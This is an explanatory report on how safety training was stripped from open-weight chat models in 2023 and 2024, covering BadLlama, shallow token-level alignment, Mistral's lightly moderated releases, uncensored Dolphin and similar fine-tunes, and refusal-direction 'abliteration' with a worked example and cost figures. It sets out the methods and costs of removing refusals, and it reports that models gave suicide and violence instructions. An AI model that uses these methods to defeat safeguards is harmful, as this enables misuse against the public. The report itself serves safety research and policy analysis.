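Gade and colleagues retrained the 13B model without LoRA or similar shortcuts and still spent less than $200. They compared the resulting model, BadLlama, with Hartford's uncensored WizardLM, a 13B model derived from Llama 2 and trained on filtered conversations. On 520 harmful instructions, Llama 2-Chat refused 99%, Hartford's model 13% and BadLlama 2%. Three contractors who did not know which model had written each answer also judged responses to the 783 requests. BadLlama followed 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech, while Hartford's model followed 60–80%.

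In the autumn of 2023, a leading public "uncensored" model still refused a fair number of requests, and a small research team could remove considerably more of the refusals. Neither Palisade-linked team released its modified weights or training data, which was a reasonable precaution but means outsiders can't repeat these two experiments exactly. The reason to believe their results is that Yang and Qi independently got similar ones.

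### Why so little training is enough

In *unRLHF*, a blog post about the BadLlama work, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) compare safety training to a fence around abilities that the model still has from pretraining. Removing the safety training is far cheaper than creating those abilities. They estimate that the computing to pretrain the 13B model cost about $550,000.

That explains why the job is cheap, but not why five training steps make such a difference. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the October paper, argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After an opening like that, the model needs little further safety training to avoid giving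 instructions, because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give them.

The researchers tested this on the 7B base model, which normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When they forced its replies to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they started chat models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

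They then measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token w. The measure, KL divergence, is the sum over all tokens of p_chat(w) × log[p_chat(w) / p_base(w)]. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were similar to those of a model without safety training.

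Little in ordinary safety training pushes its effect beyond the opening of a reply. People who write example answers for training don't normally begin with half a set of harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening to penalize.

Fine-tuning undoes safety training quickly because it most strongly adjusts the model's worst predictions. For a request x and a desired answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimizes the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), in which unlikely tokens have large terms. If a chat model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and a later token a probability of 0.5, the first adds 6.9 to the sum and the later one only 0.7. The early tokens therefore dominate the first few updates, and the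 model only has to learn to begin its answer differently. When Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 harmful examples, the harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the opening tokens are the cause. Better evidence is that fine-tuning preserved more of the safety training when it penalized large changes to those tokens. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could adopt such a penalty, but it would not protect open-weight models, since anyone trying to remove the refusals would leave it out.

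*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) later found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless content increasingly well as a reply gets longer, even when the model keeps writing. The model may therefore still detect the harm without acting on it. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. This made models harder to trick by supplying the opening of an answer, but that attack is easier to withstand than retraining.

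### Publication dates and working time

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. The papers by Yang and Qi appeared about eleven weeks later, in early October. Gade, Ladish and Lermen published their blog post on 12 October, and Gade and colleagues submitted the BadLlama paper on 31 October, 86 and 105 days after the release. The 70B paper also dates from October, between 75 and 105 days after the release.

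These intervals are a poor measure of how long it takes to remove refusals. Yang's training run used one GPU-hour. At the $1.50 per GPU-hour that Gade and colleagues assumed, $200 buys about 133 GPU-hours, or five and a half days on a single GPU, and that is an upper limit.

Research took up most of the eleven to fifteen weeks. One of Yang's test sets is dated 25 August, and OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning only that month, so neither team could have finished its experiments much before September. Gade had spent part of the summer trying to make Alpaca, an assistant based on the first LLaMA, behave like a base model again. This cost about $50 but gave erratic results, and Gade and colleagues changed their approach after Llama 2 came out.

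Someone who already had a suitable set of examples could probably have modified the 7B or 13B chat model within a day of its release, but whether anybody did is unknown. The papers don't date the first public variant made from Llama 2-Chat either, because the Palisade-linked teams kept their models private, but they show that the method worked by October at the latest.

Removing safety training soon took even less time. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from Llama 3 on a single GPU in one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. According to the paper, this usually took tens of GPU-hours in 2023, though Yang's one-hour run suggests that the improvement for small models was smaller than that comparison implies.

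### Open release and the public base models

The four papers agree on the facts but not on what developers should do about them. Gade and colleagues concluded that safety fine-tuning "cannot be considered an effective defense" against misuse once the weights are public. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing it, because a release is irreversible. They accepted that open weights allow some valuable research and that the risks from models of the time were limited, but worried about more capable successors. Later tests on Llama 3 give that worry some support. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, found in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that removing safeguards exposed greater dangerous capabilities in larger models.

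Yang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same results. They supported open release and wanted to make it safer by filtering harmful text out of training data, developing safeguards that are harder to remove, or building models that stop working when someone retrains them for harm. These were research proposals, and none was available to a developer about to publish a model in 2023.

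Qi and colleagues questioned how much safer closed models were if customers could fine-tune them. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo results make this a fair point, but a closed provider can still, for example, inspect the training data or add its own safety examples. Mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Nobody can impose such measures on a person fine-tuning a downloaded model. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, warned that no existing mitigation was guaranteed to work. It also said that ten harmful examples made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat answer "most" harmful prompts, which slightly overstates Llama 2-Chat's rate of 50%.

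Meta had also published the base models, so undoing the chat model's safety training arguably gave people little that they didn't already have. Qi's later measurements support this argument, since the unmodified 7B base model had a harmful-answer rate of 68.6%. Gade, Ladish and Lermen had expected Meta to release only the chat models, and were "quite surprised" to see the base weights too.

A chat model is a better starting point than a base model. Yang and colleagues targeted chat models partly because base models are poor at following instructions, and Gade's team gave a similar reason. Retraining a chat model also takes far fewer examples, perhaps a hundred. A human rater found BadLlama's answers to harmful requests more helpful than those of Hartford's WizardLM in every category, but this is weak evidence because the two models differed in their training data as well as their starting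 point.

The reply is therefore largely right about Llama 2, although removing the chat model's refusals made misuse more convenient. It does not apply when a developer publishes only an instruct model.

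## Mistral 7B and Mixtral, released with little safety training

In September 2023, two months after Llama 2, the Paris company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with hardly any safety training. It released a larger model, Mixtral, with similarly little safety training that December. Volunteers published "uncensored" versions of each within a week. Because the models had so little safety training to begin with, those dates don't show how fast people can remove it.

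### What Mistral 7B would answer

Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on Twitter with no explanation. File-sharing programs use magnet links to find people who have a copy of a file. 404 Media pointed out in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* that nobody could delete the model as long as one person kept sharing it. 404 Media dates the post to a Tuesday, which would be 26 September, but the company's announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), is dated Wednesday, 27 September, possibly because of the time difference between Paris and the United States.

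Mistral AI released a base model and a chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, under a permissive license. It fine-tuned the chat version on instruction datasets publicly available on Hugging Face, and presented it as a demonstration that the base model was easy to adapt. The announcement does not mention any safety training.

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions with the model's answers, and 404 Media ran its own tests. The model gave instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse, and discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing. It refused some requests, but inconsistently. It wouldn't tell a user how to beat his wife and suggested a therapist instead, yet it gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street. Like WizardLM, it may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in its training data.

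Published weights don't change, so later tests of the same version show how it would have answered at release. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models with 100 blunt requests about suicide, violence, illegal goods, fraud and child abuse, and trained annotators judged the answers. Mistral 7B Instruct answered 49% of the requests unsafely, while the 13B Llama 2-Chat gave no unsafe answers. One older open model did worse than Mistral's, at 69%.

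With so little safety training, the model rarely refused harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill time at an airport. Mistral 7B Instruct fully or partly refused 4 of them. The 70B Llama 2-Chat refused 74, or 149 with Meta's original default instructions. Mistral's model also complied with even the worst of the test's unsafe prompts.

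### Criticism of the release and Mistral's response

Röttger's main complaint to 404 Media was that Mistral had not published any safety tests or even mentioned safety. Röttger thought that a company deliberately sharing an "unmoderated" model should have said so from the start, and that a well-funded company had a particular duty to do so when it was promoting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind.

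Mistral argued for open models in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), published with the release. In passages quoted by 404 Media, the company called community-backed development the surest way to fight censorship and bias, and said open models would let public institutions and private companies check AI systems for flaws. Röttger's list is a good example of such a check, and it took only days. But Mistral's argument for publishing weights doesn't explain why it left out safety results.

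Mistral did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but it changed its release page. 404 Media used an archived copy to establish that Mistral added a statement that the chat model "does not have any moderation mechanism" some time after Röttger tweeted the model's answers. Röttger and colleagues, who had also sent their results to Mistral, describe the note as saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated, but its wording is less definite. In it, Mistral calls the model a quick demonstration and invites the community to help make it respect guardrails.

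Mistral also wrote a guardrail system prompt, a short instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model to avoid harmful content. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the company's paper on the model, reports that the model declined all 175 unsafe test requests with this prompt. Vidgen and colleagues used the same prompt on their own requests and still got unsafe answers to 10%. The system prompt also raised the model's full or partial refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 4 to 47.

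A business running a public chatbot would probably accept that trade, but someone running the weights at home can leave the prompt out. Tremendous' *mistral ai has almost no guardrails* (2023) shows how confusing this could be. The model gave a blogger suicide instructions one evening but not the next morning, and the blogger concluded that the problem had been fixed. If the blogger was using a hosted copy, its operator could have added a system prompt overnight, although models also vary from one attempt to the next. Either way, the copies people had already downloaded did not change.

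### Mixtral 8x7B

Mistral released its next model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same way. On 8 December 2023 it tweeted a link to an 87 GB torrent, again without explanation, and it published a description three days later, according to Willison's *Mixtral of experts* (2023). Mixtral is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains eight groups of parameters and a small router network picks two of them to process each token. It therefore uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time and runs about as fast as a 12.9B model. Mistral AI reported in its announcement, also titled *Mixtral of experts* (2023), that the model matched or beat Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks.

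Mistral's announcement on 11 December came with an instruct version of Mixtral. The company had trained it with supervised examples and preference optimization, the same stages in which other developers teach refusals, but the stated aim was careful instruction following. Mistral said that users could prompt the model to avoid some outputs, but that without such a prompt it would "just follow whatever instructions are given". The model's Hugging Face page has the same notice about missing moderation as the earlier model's.

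*Mixtral 8X7B* (dsdanielpark, 2023) contains what appears to be a copy of Mistral's documentation, which says the models "are not tuned for safety" because Mistral wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. This resembles Hartford's argument that the organization running a service should set the rules. Mistral had now done part of what Röttger asked by disclosing the lack of safeguards. The announcement included results on social bias but none on dangerous requests.

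### The first uncensored fine-tunes

The earliest dated uncensored fine-tune of Mistral 7B is Synthia-7B-v1.3, by Migel Tissera. Its repository dates from 28 September, one day after Mistral 7B was announced (migtissera, 2023, *SynthIA-7B-v1.3*). A second account uploaded a compressed copy the same day (Undi95, 2023, *Synthia-7B-v1.3-GGUF*), so the finished weights were almost certainly public by then.

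Tissera managed this by reusing an existing project. In notes that TheBloke reproduced in *Synthia 7B V1.3*, Tissera lists one change from the previous version, replacing the Llama 2 7B base model with Mistral's. Tissera also states that all Synthia models are uncensored. The notes include scores on four general benchmarks, including 62.3 on MMLU (Mistral reported 60.1 for its base model), but not how often the model refuses.

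Hartford, who publishes as Cognitive Computations, released his first Dolphin model for Mistral 7B on 2 October, five days after the announcement, according to the commit history of Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b* (2023). That history doesn't show which weights he started from, but his usual practice of training base models on filtered conversations suggests he used the base model. Ollama's *dolphin-mistral* page lists five more versions up to March 2024 and 1.3 million downloads.

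Hartford writes in *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b* that he started training on Mixtral on 9 December, the day after the torrent appeared and before his usual training software supported the new design. He restarted when the software added support for an unofficial conversion of the model, and again on 11 December when Mistral published its official version. The history of Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b* (2023) shows that he uploaded the weights of Dolphin 2.5 on 14 December, six days after the torrent and three days after the official release. Hartford had again filtered refusals out of the training data, and his description in Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.5 Mixtral 8x7b* indicates that he began with the base model.

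Tissera may have been quicker here too. A Mixtral version of Synthia was public by 12 December, when TheBloke uploaded compressed copies (TheBloke, 2023, *Synthia-MoE-v3-Mixtral-8x7B-GGUF*). Tissera's notes for this model, reproduced in TheBloke's *Synthia MoE v3 Mixtral 8x7B*, don't call it uncensored, but the suggested system prompt includes the instruction to "always answer without hesitation". Tissera had already described every Synthia model as uncensored, so whether to count this one is a matter of judgement. Counting it would cut Mixtral's lag from six days to four.

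### Timing a removal when there is little to remove

Hartford made Dolphin Mixtral by training Mixtral's base model, so he didn't remove anything from Mistral's instruct model. By Mistral's own account, the instruct model would already do whatever it was told. DailyAI's *Dolphin Mixtral* (2023) was therefore wrong to say that a researcher had released a version of Mixtral "with its alignment completely removed".

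The "uncensored" Dolphin wasn't completely compliant either. In December 2023, a reader of Hartford's post complained that it had refused to answer a question about getting away with murder. Hartford replied that his data contained no refusals but that the base model still had opinions of its own, and he advised using a system prompt to make it comply. At the time, Mistral was recommending a prompt to make its official model refuse.

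The lag between a model's release and a stripped variant is informative when the original refuses nearly everything harmful and the variant refuses almost nothing, as with Llama 2-Chat and the models that researchers retrained that autumn. On Vidgen's requests, a variant of Llama 2-Chat 13B that answered everything would raise the share of unsafe answers from 0% to 100%. Mistral 7B Instruct already gave unsafe answers to 49%, so there was about half as much safety behavior to remove. People who wanted a compliant chat model could get most of what they wanted from Mistral on the day of its release.

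Ordinary fine-tuning could also raise Mistral's refusal rate. Vidgen and colleagues tested two versions of Zephyr, a chat model derived from Mistral 7B. The two versions gave unsafe answers to 9% and 36% of the requests, both lower rates than that of Mistral's own chat model. Without a test, nobody can tell whether Synthia was more or less compliant than Mistral 7B Instruct.

This distorts any trend that includes these releases. The first uncensored derivative took one day for Llama 2, one day for Mistral 7B and six days for Mixtral (or four, counting Synthia). Mixtral's lag mostly reflects how long it took to get the training software working. The model had an unfamiliar design and came without instructions, and Hartford had to start over twice while the software was being adapted to it. A chart of these lags would wrongly suggest that safety training suddenly became harder to remove in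 December 2023.

Mistral 7B's one-day lag makes the 2023 lags look shorter, which could hide a real speed-up in later years, while Mixtral's six-day lag could make removal appear to speed up when it had not. If nobody bothers to edit an instruct model because it rarely refuses, the lag to its first edited variant may be very long, and a careless reader could mistake that for robust safety training. Any trend in removal speed should leave out both releases, or at least list each lag alongside the original model's refusal rate.

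### Later Mistral models and the Venice edition

Mistral's later instruct models refused somewhat more, though not consistently. By late December 2023, at least one user had complained that version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct moralized. The model declined to explain how to build a nuclear bomb, even though that month's documentation described the models as not tuned for safety. Version 0.3, which *Refuse without Refusal* tested, still complied with most clearly harmful requests. Some reported refusals did not come from the weights. In the Hugging Face discussion *Mistral*, a user of hosted Mistral models found that Mixtral would no longer answer simple questions about investing or depression, and blamed a newly added system prompt.

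People went on making uncensored versions anyway. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid Hartford to make Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition from Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The goal was "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B", according to a description preserved in wolfhimself's copy, *witherclone20merged*. The original existed by 16 June 2025, the date of a compressed copy published by synergy-float, but exactly how long after Mistral Small's release it appeared is unknown.

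According to 10a Labs, Hartford combined fine-tuning with orthogonalization, the weight edit behind abliteration. His earlier method relied on filtered data alone. The change suggests that by 2025 there were refusals worth editing out, although they could have come from Mistral's training or remained after his own fine-tuning. Venice, which was selling the product, reported that the finished model refused 2.2% of the requests in its test. Without a figure for the unmodified Mistral Small on the same requests, it is hard to know how much Hartford's changes reduced refusals.

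The Venice edition still spread well beyond the company that ordered it. 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face and found Dolphin models of all kinds in 30% of the applications it identified as using uncensored models.

No refusal-free variant of Mistral Large 4 is on record as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because Mistral published the weights only in late October and the 10a Labs survey stops in early March.

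## Llama 3 and the first models with refusals edited out, April to July 2024

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, according to the license text reproduced in Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3*. It came in 8B and 70B sizes, each with a base model and an instruct model. Unlike Mistral's early models, the instruct models refused most harmful requests. Retrained versions of the 8B instruct model began to appear about two days after the release. By early May, volunteers were also publishing versions with the refusals edited out without any training, using a method that researchers had made public days earlier.

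### Retrained versions, 20 to 24 April

The table lists the dated versions from the first three weeks.

| Date (2024) | Model | Starting weights | How its maker changed it | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Unholy 8B | 8B instruct | Retraining | 2 |
| 20 or 21 April | Dolphin 2.9 8B | 8B base | Training on filtered data | 2 or 3 |
| 23 April | Lexi 8B | 8B instruct | Almost certainly retraining | 5 |
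| By 24 April | Dolphin 2.9 70B | 70B base | Training on filtered data | 6 at most |
| 1 May | "Orthogonalized" 8B | Probably 8B instruct | Editing | 13 |
| 2 May | Unholy 8B OAS | Unholy 8B | Editing a retrained model | 14 |
| 7 May | "Abliterated" 8B and 70B | 8B and 70B instruct | Editing | 19 |

A volunteer known as Undi95 made Unholy. Featherless' *Undi95/Llama-3-Unholy-8B* (2024) dates it to 20 April, though that catalogue date may be slightly too early, and lists Meta's 8B instruct model as its starting point. Undi95's notes to a sibling version give the same starting point. Unholy is therefore a dated variant made by retraining the instruct weights, which is the kind of evidence missing for Llama 2.

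Undi95 promised only "basic uncensoring" and warned that certain words in a prompt, including "assistant", might still trigger a refusal. Undi95 stopped after three of four planned passes through the training data because three seemed to be enough, according to the original notes reproduced in Erkhov's *Llama-3-Unholy-8B*. One user complained that after three passes through that data, Llama 3 still moralized far more than even moderately uncensored Mistral models, but another tried four fairly rough requests and met no refusals.

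Featherless' *dphn/dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b* (2024) lists the same catalogue date for Hartford's Dolphin 2.9, but he and his collaborators again started from the base model and filtered their data. Training took two and a half days on eight GPUs, so even if they began the moment Llama 3 came out, they could hardly have finished before the middle of 20 April. That makes the catalogue date only just possible. The repository history in Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b* shows that Hartford added a license file on 21 April, which may be closer to the day people could first download the model.

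The next retrained instruct model was Lexi, by a user called Orenguteng. Featherless' *Orenguteng/Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* (2024) dates it to 23 April. That date is fairly secure, because Orenguteng made the first commit to *Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-GGUF*, which holds the compressed copies, on the same day. *Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* doesn't explain how the refusals were removed, but the editing method was not yet public.

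Lexi is also the earliest of these models with published benchmark scores. It scored 67.68 on MMLU, compared with about 68 for Llama 3 8B, so the retraining had not obviously damaged its general knowledge. Orenguteng said it would comply with any request, "even unethical ones", but published no test of that.

The 70B version of Dolphin took slightly longer. A Hugging Face user's profile page, *Ethan Petersen*, lists two compressed copies last updated on 24 April and another on 25 April, so the original must have existed by then and was very probably public. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes say in *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b* that they started from the 70B base model, and that an error in the training data made their model talk too much about its system prompt. The error had nothing to do with refusals and is the kind that occurs when a small team turns a base model into a chat model within a week.

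### The refusal direction

By 28 April, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues had posted a preview of their research on how chat models refuse. They had first looked for the individual parts of the network responsible for refusals, but learned little from them and tried a simpler approach. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed on 17 June.

A model represents each token of a request as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, this list marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The researchers ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives an arrow that points from the typical harmless request toward the typical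 harmful one. This arrow is their estimate of the refusal direction.

Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, and these averaged (7, 1) for harmful requests and (4, −3) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by that length gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8).

A new harmful request produces activations (11, −2). Multiplying these by the matching numbers in the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), and adding the results gives the distance along that direction: 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) = 5. Subtracting five steps in that direction, or (3, 4), leaves (8, −6). The same calculation for this point gives 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × (−6) = 0, so none of the refusal signal remains.

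This sum is already zero for the harmless average, so the operation doesn't move it. The new request is now at (8, −6), which is still a different point from the harmless average at (4, −3). Whatever else the model had computed about the request is kept. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and removing one takes very little away from it.

The researchers could do this subtraction every time the model ran, or change the weights once so that no part of the network could add anything in the refusal direction. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but changing the weights produces an ordinary model that its maker can upload like any other. Volunteers later called this edit abliteration.

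Adding the direction to harmless requests made models refuse those too, which suggests that it helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The paper also examines a jailbreak that attaches a string of apparent gibberish to a request. The string strongly suppressed the same direction, but the researchers tested only one string on one small model.

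The researchers did not know how a model computes the direction, and said it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. They presented the work more as proof that such a direction exists than as a study of the best way to find it, and warned that their findings might not hold for larger or future models.

### Refusals and benchmark scores after editing

The paper covers 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As released, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. The edit nearly eliminated those refusals in every family.

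A second test, on 159 requests, counted only answers that a classifier judged harmful. It covered three sizes each of Qwen and Llama 2-Chat. The share of harmful answers from the Qwen models rose from 7–9.5% to 78–84.3%. The Llama 2-Chat models started at 0.5% or less and reached only 4.4% at 70B, 6.9% at 13B and 22.6% at 7B.

Those low figures for Llama 2-Chat come from runs with Meta's default safety instructions. Without the instructions, the same edited models gave harmful answers to between 61.0% and 79.9% of the requests. The researchers guess that the edit disables refusal but leaves the model good at following instructions, including an instruction to be safe. Since users can delete Meta's instructions, the higher figures are more relevant here.

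Even going by the higher figures, editing seems to have removed refusals less thoroughly than the best retraining did. After Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat 70B, it refused 0.6% of harmful requests, while the edited 70B model failed to give a harmful answer 37.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because the requests were different and a model can give a useless answer without refusing.

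Removing refusals had little effect on general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on a set of school math problems. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had a score change larger than the margin of error on any of the standard tests.

The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because they believe a common falsehood. The five largest models all scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points lower on it after editing. The paper attributes this to the questions' subjects, conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to those that models learn to refuse. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar drop after retraining. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a later analysis, calls the drop from editing small but consistently replicated. It adds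 that the usual check for damage, which compares the edited model's predictions with the original's, doesn't detect the drop. An edited model can therefore pass that check and still be slightly more likely to repeat a popular falsehood.

### The first edited models, 1 to 7 May

The first edited Llama 3 on record is *Llama-3-8b-Orthogonalized-exl2* (hjhj3168, 2024), from an otherwise obscure account. Its commit history begins on 1 May, a few days after the preview appeared. "Orthogonalized" is the mathematical term for removing a component in this way. The only description is "for research purposes only", which doesn't identify the starting weights. They were probably those of the instruct model, because a compressed copy of hjhj3168's follow-up is titled *Exllama v2 Llama-3-8B-Instruct-ortho-v2* and the base model had hardly any refusals to remove.

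The first commit created the repository and may not have included the weights. The date of the second edited model, *Llama3-Unholy-8B-OAS*, is more certain, because Undi95 uploaded a folder of files on 2 May and every change in the history dates from that day. Undi95 had applied the edit to Unholy, which had already been retrained, so this model is weaker evidence of what editing alone can do. The edit does suggest that Undi95 thought Unholy still had refusals worth removing.

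On 7 May, a volunteer called failspy published edited versions of both the 8B and 70B instruct models. Featherless' *failspy/llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) gives that date for the larger one and lists Meta's 70B instruct model as its starting point. The page history of failspy's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated* shows that the smaller model's description was uploaded the same day. This was 19 days after Meta's release and much later than the 70B Dolphin, but failspy had edited Meta's own chat model, whereas Dolphin replaced Meta's chat training with Hartford's.

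Until then, people had called the technique orthogonalization or "orthogonal activation steering", the OAS in the name of Undi95's model. The name that stuck was "abliterated", which combines "ablate", meaning to remove, with "obliterated". According to Featherless, in an entry for a later version dated 28 May, failspy wanted to distinguish these models from the usual "uncensored" fine-tunes. The word also helps trace a model's origins, since a model with "abliterated" in its title probably began as an instruct model, while "uncensored" doesn't indicate the starting weights.

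### What the makers admitted

The people who made the edited models were fairly modest about them. In the *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, failspy warned that the model might still refuse a request, misunderstand it or "lecture you about ethics/safety". It might also have "interesting quirks", because the method was so new and failspy had not tested the model extensively. The *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card* repeated the warnings, asked users to report anything odd and described the edit as the most primitive way of using the technique.

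For the second 8B version, failspy used more data to locate the direction and claimed in *Model Card for Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* that the model was much better at answering without disclaimers. The first version had presumably been adding them. A copy of the notes to the third version, *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3*, explains that failspy never made a second 70B version, to avoid spending computing time on a model that might not be better. It also reports that the latest method seemed to cause fewer hallucinations, or invented facts. This was failspy's impression, not a measurement, but it implies that earlier versions had hallucinated more than they should have, which the benchmarks in the research paper would not necessarily have caught.

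On 13 June, four days before the date on the research paper, a Hugging Face tutorial called *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024) said the technique would let a model respond to "all types of prompts". Neither failspy's notes nor the later figures for Llama 2-Chat support a claim that strong.

### What editing changed about the pace

Retraining, rather than editing, produced the first Llama 3 that would answer harmful requests, about a week before the preview came out. The 13 days between Llama 3's release and the first edited model overstate how long the edit takes, because for most of that time no one outside the research team had the method. Once it was public, a volunteer needed only a few days to apply it to Llama 3. For any model released after that, the method would already be available on release day.

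The bigger advantage of editing a model over retraining it was that editing took less preparation. Retraining requires a set of requests with compliant answers and a training run, often followed by a few more if the first goes badly. Editing requires only short lists of harmful and harmless requests, without answers, and enough computing power to run the model. The paper used a few hundred requests and put the computing cost for a 70B model at less than $5.

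The same lists also work on new models. Arditi and colleagues applied one procedure to 13 models of very different sizes, made by four companies and trained to refuse in two different ways. failspy had already used it on Microsoft's Phi-3 before publishing the 70B Llama. Sung and Tissera had shown in 2023 that a retraining set is reusable too, but each new model needs its own training run. Editing varies little enough between models that others later automated it.

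It is less clear that editing was better than retraining for someone who could do both. When a reader of the preview raised this, Neel Nanda, who supervised the research, replied that he did not consider editing a qualitative improvement on fine-tuning, though it might suit people with little computer memory or a tight budget. Simon Lermen, who had retrained Llama 2-Chat 70B the year before, still used editing, with Arditi's help, when he needed a version of Llama 3 70B that would not refuse.

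The researchers also defended publishing the method. They conceded that it "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards but argued that it doesn't substantially alter the risk of releasing open weights, since people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The dates largely support this, as Unholy, Lexi and both sizes of Dolphin all came out before the preview, or at least before anyone had published a model made with the method. The argument is weaker as a forecast. Removing safeguards was easier in May than in April for a hobbyist with no training data or fine-tuning experience, and developers have since had to design defenses specifically against the edit.

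### Badllama 3

*Badllama 3*, by Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, is dated 1 July 2024 and compares editing with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first, QLoRA, is the memory-saving method that Sung had used. The second, ReFT, adjusts a model's activations instead of its weights and trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters.

With QLoRA, removing the safety training from the 8B model took 5 minutes on one A100 and cost less than 50 cents. The 70B model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. On a processor that Google offers for free, the 8B model took half an hour. *Badllama 3* claims that newer methods cut these times by a factor of three to five. Its headline figure of one minute for the 8B model fits that claim, but the 30 minutes it gives for the 70B model is only a third less than 45.

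These times exclude preparing the training data. Palisade already had two private datasets from its work on Llama 2, one of about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs and a better one of about 5,000. A newcomer would have had to find or write a similar dataset. At these prices, the computing for fine-tuning a 70B model cost no more than for editing one, so by the summer of 2024 the advantage of editing was that it didn't need such a dataset.

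To measure refusals, Volkov used a public set of harmful requests and a classifier that judged whether the model had attempted what the user asked. These are the results for the 70B model:

| Kind of request | Original | QLoRA | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons or drugs | 7% | 96% | 100% |
| Cybercrime | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Harassment and bullying | 8% | 100% | 80% |
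| Illegal activities | 6% | 97% | 88% |
| Misinformation | 40% | 94% | 97% |
| General harm | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Copyright | 33% | 32% | 38% |

The copyright scores hardly change because the test counts only accurate reproduction of a protected text, which depends on what the model has memorized. In the other rows, the original model attempted 6% to 40% of the requests and the modified versions attempted at least 80%. Most categories hold only a few dozen requests, so the differences between QLoRA and editing deserve little weight. ReFT did somewhat worse on the 70B model, at 77% to 96%.

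For the editing results, Palisade independently measured the edited model's behavior, but it used weights supplied by Arditi's team and did not repeat the edit itself. The score also counts attempts to answer, whether or not the answers are useful. Volkov acknowledged that a model could score highly while producing gibberish, and said only that the outputs looked reasonably good "to the naked eye" and that a proper comparison would follow.

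Volkov describes the loss of ability as minimal, which is fair for most of the benchmarks but slightly understates the loss in math. QLoRA lowered the 8B model's score on school math problems from 76.0 to 67.6, and ReFT lowered the 70B model's from 91.6 to 83.8. The edited 8B model fell to 71.4, while the edited 70B model rose slightly, to 92.5. The tests were shortened, so the scores are noisy, but all three methods lowered the 8B model's math score by at least four points.

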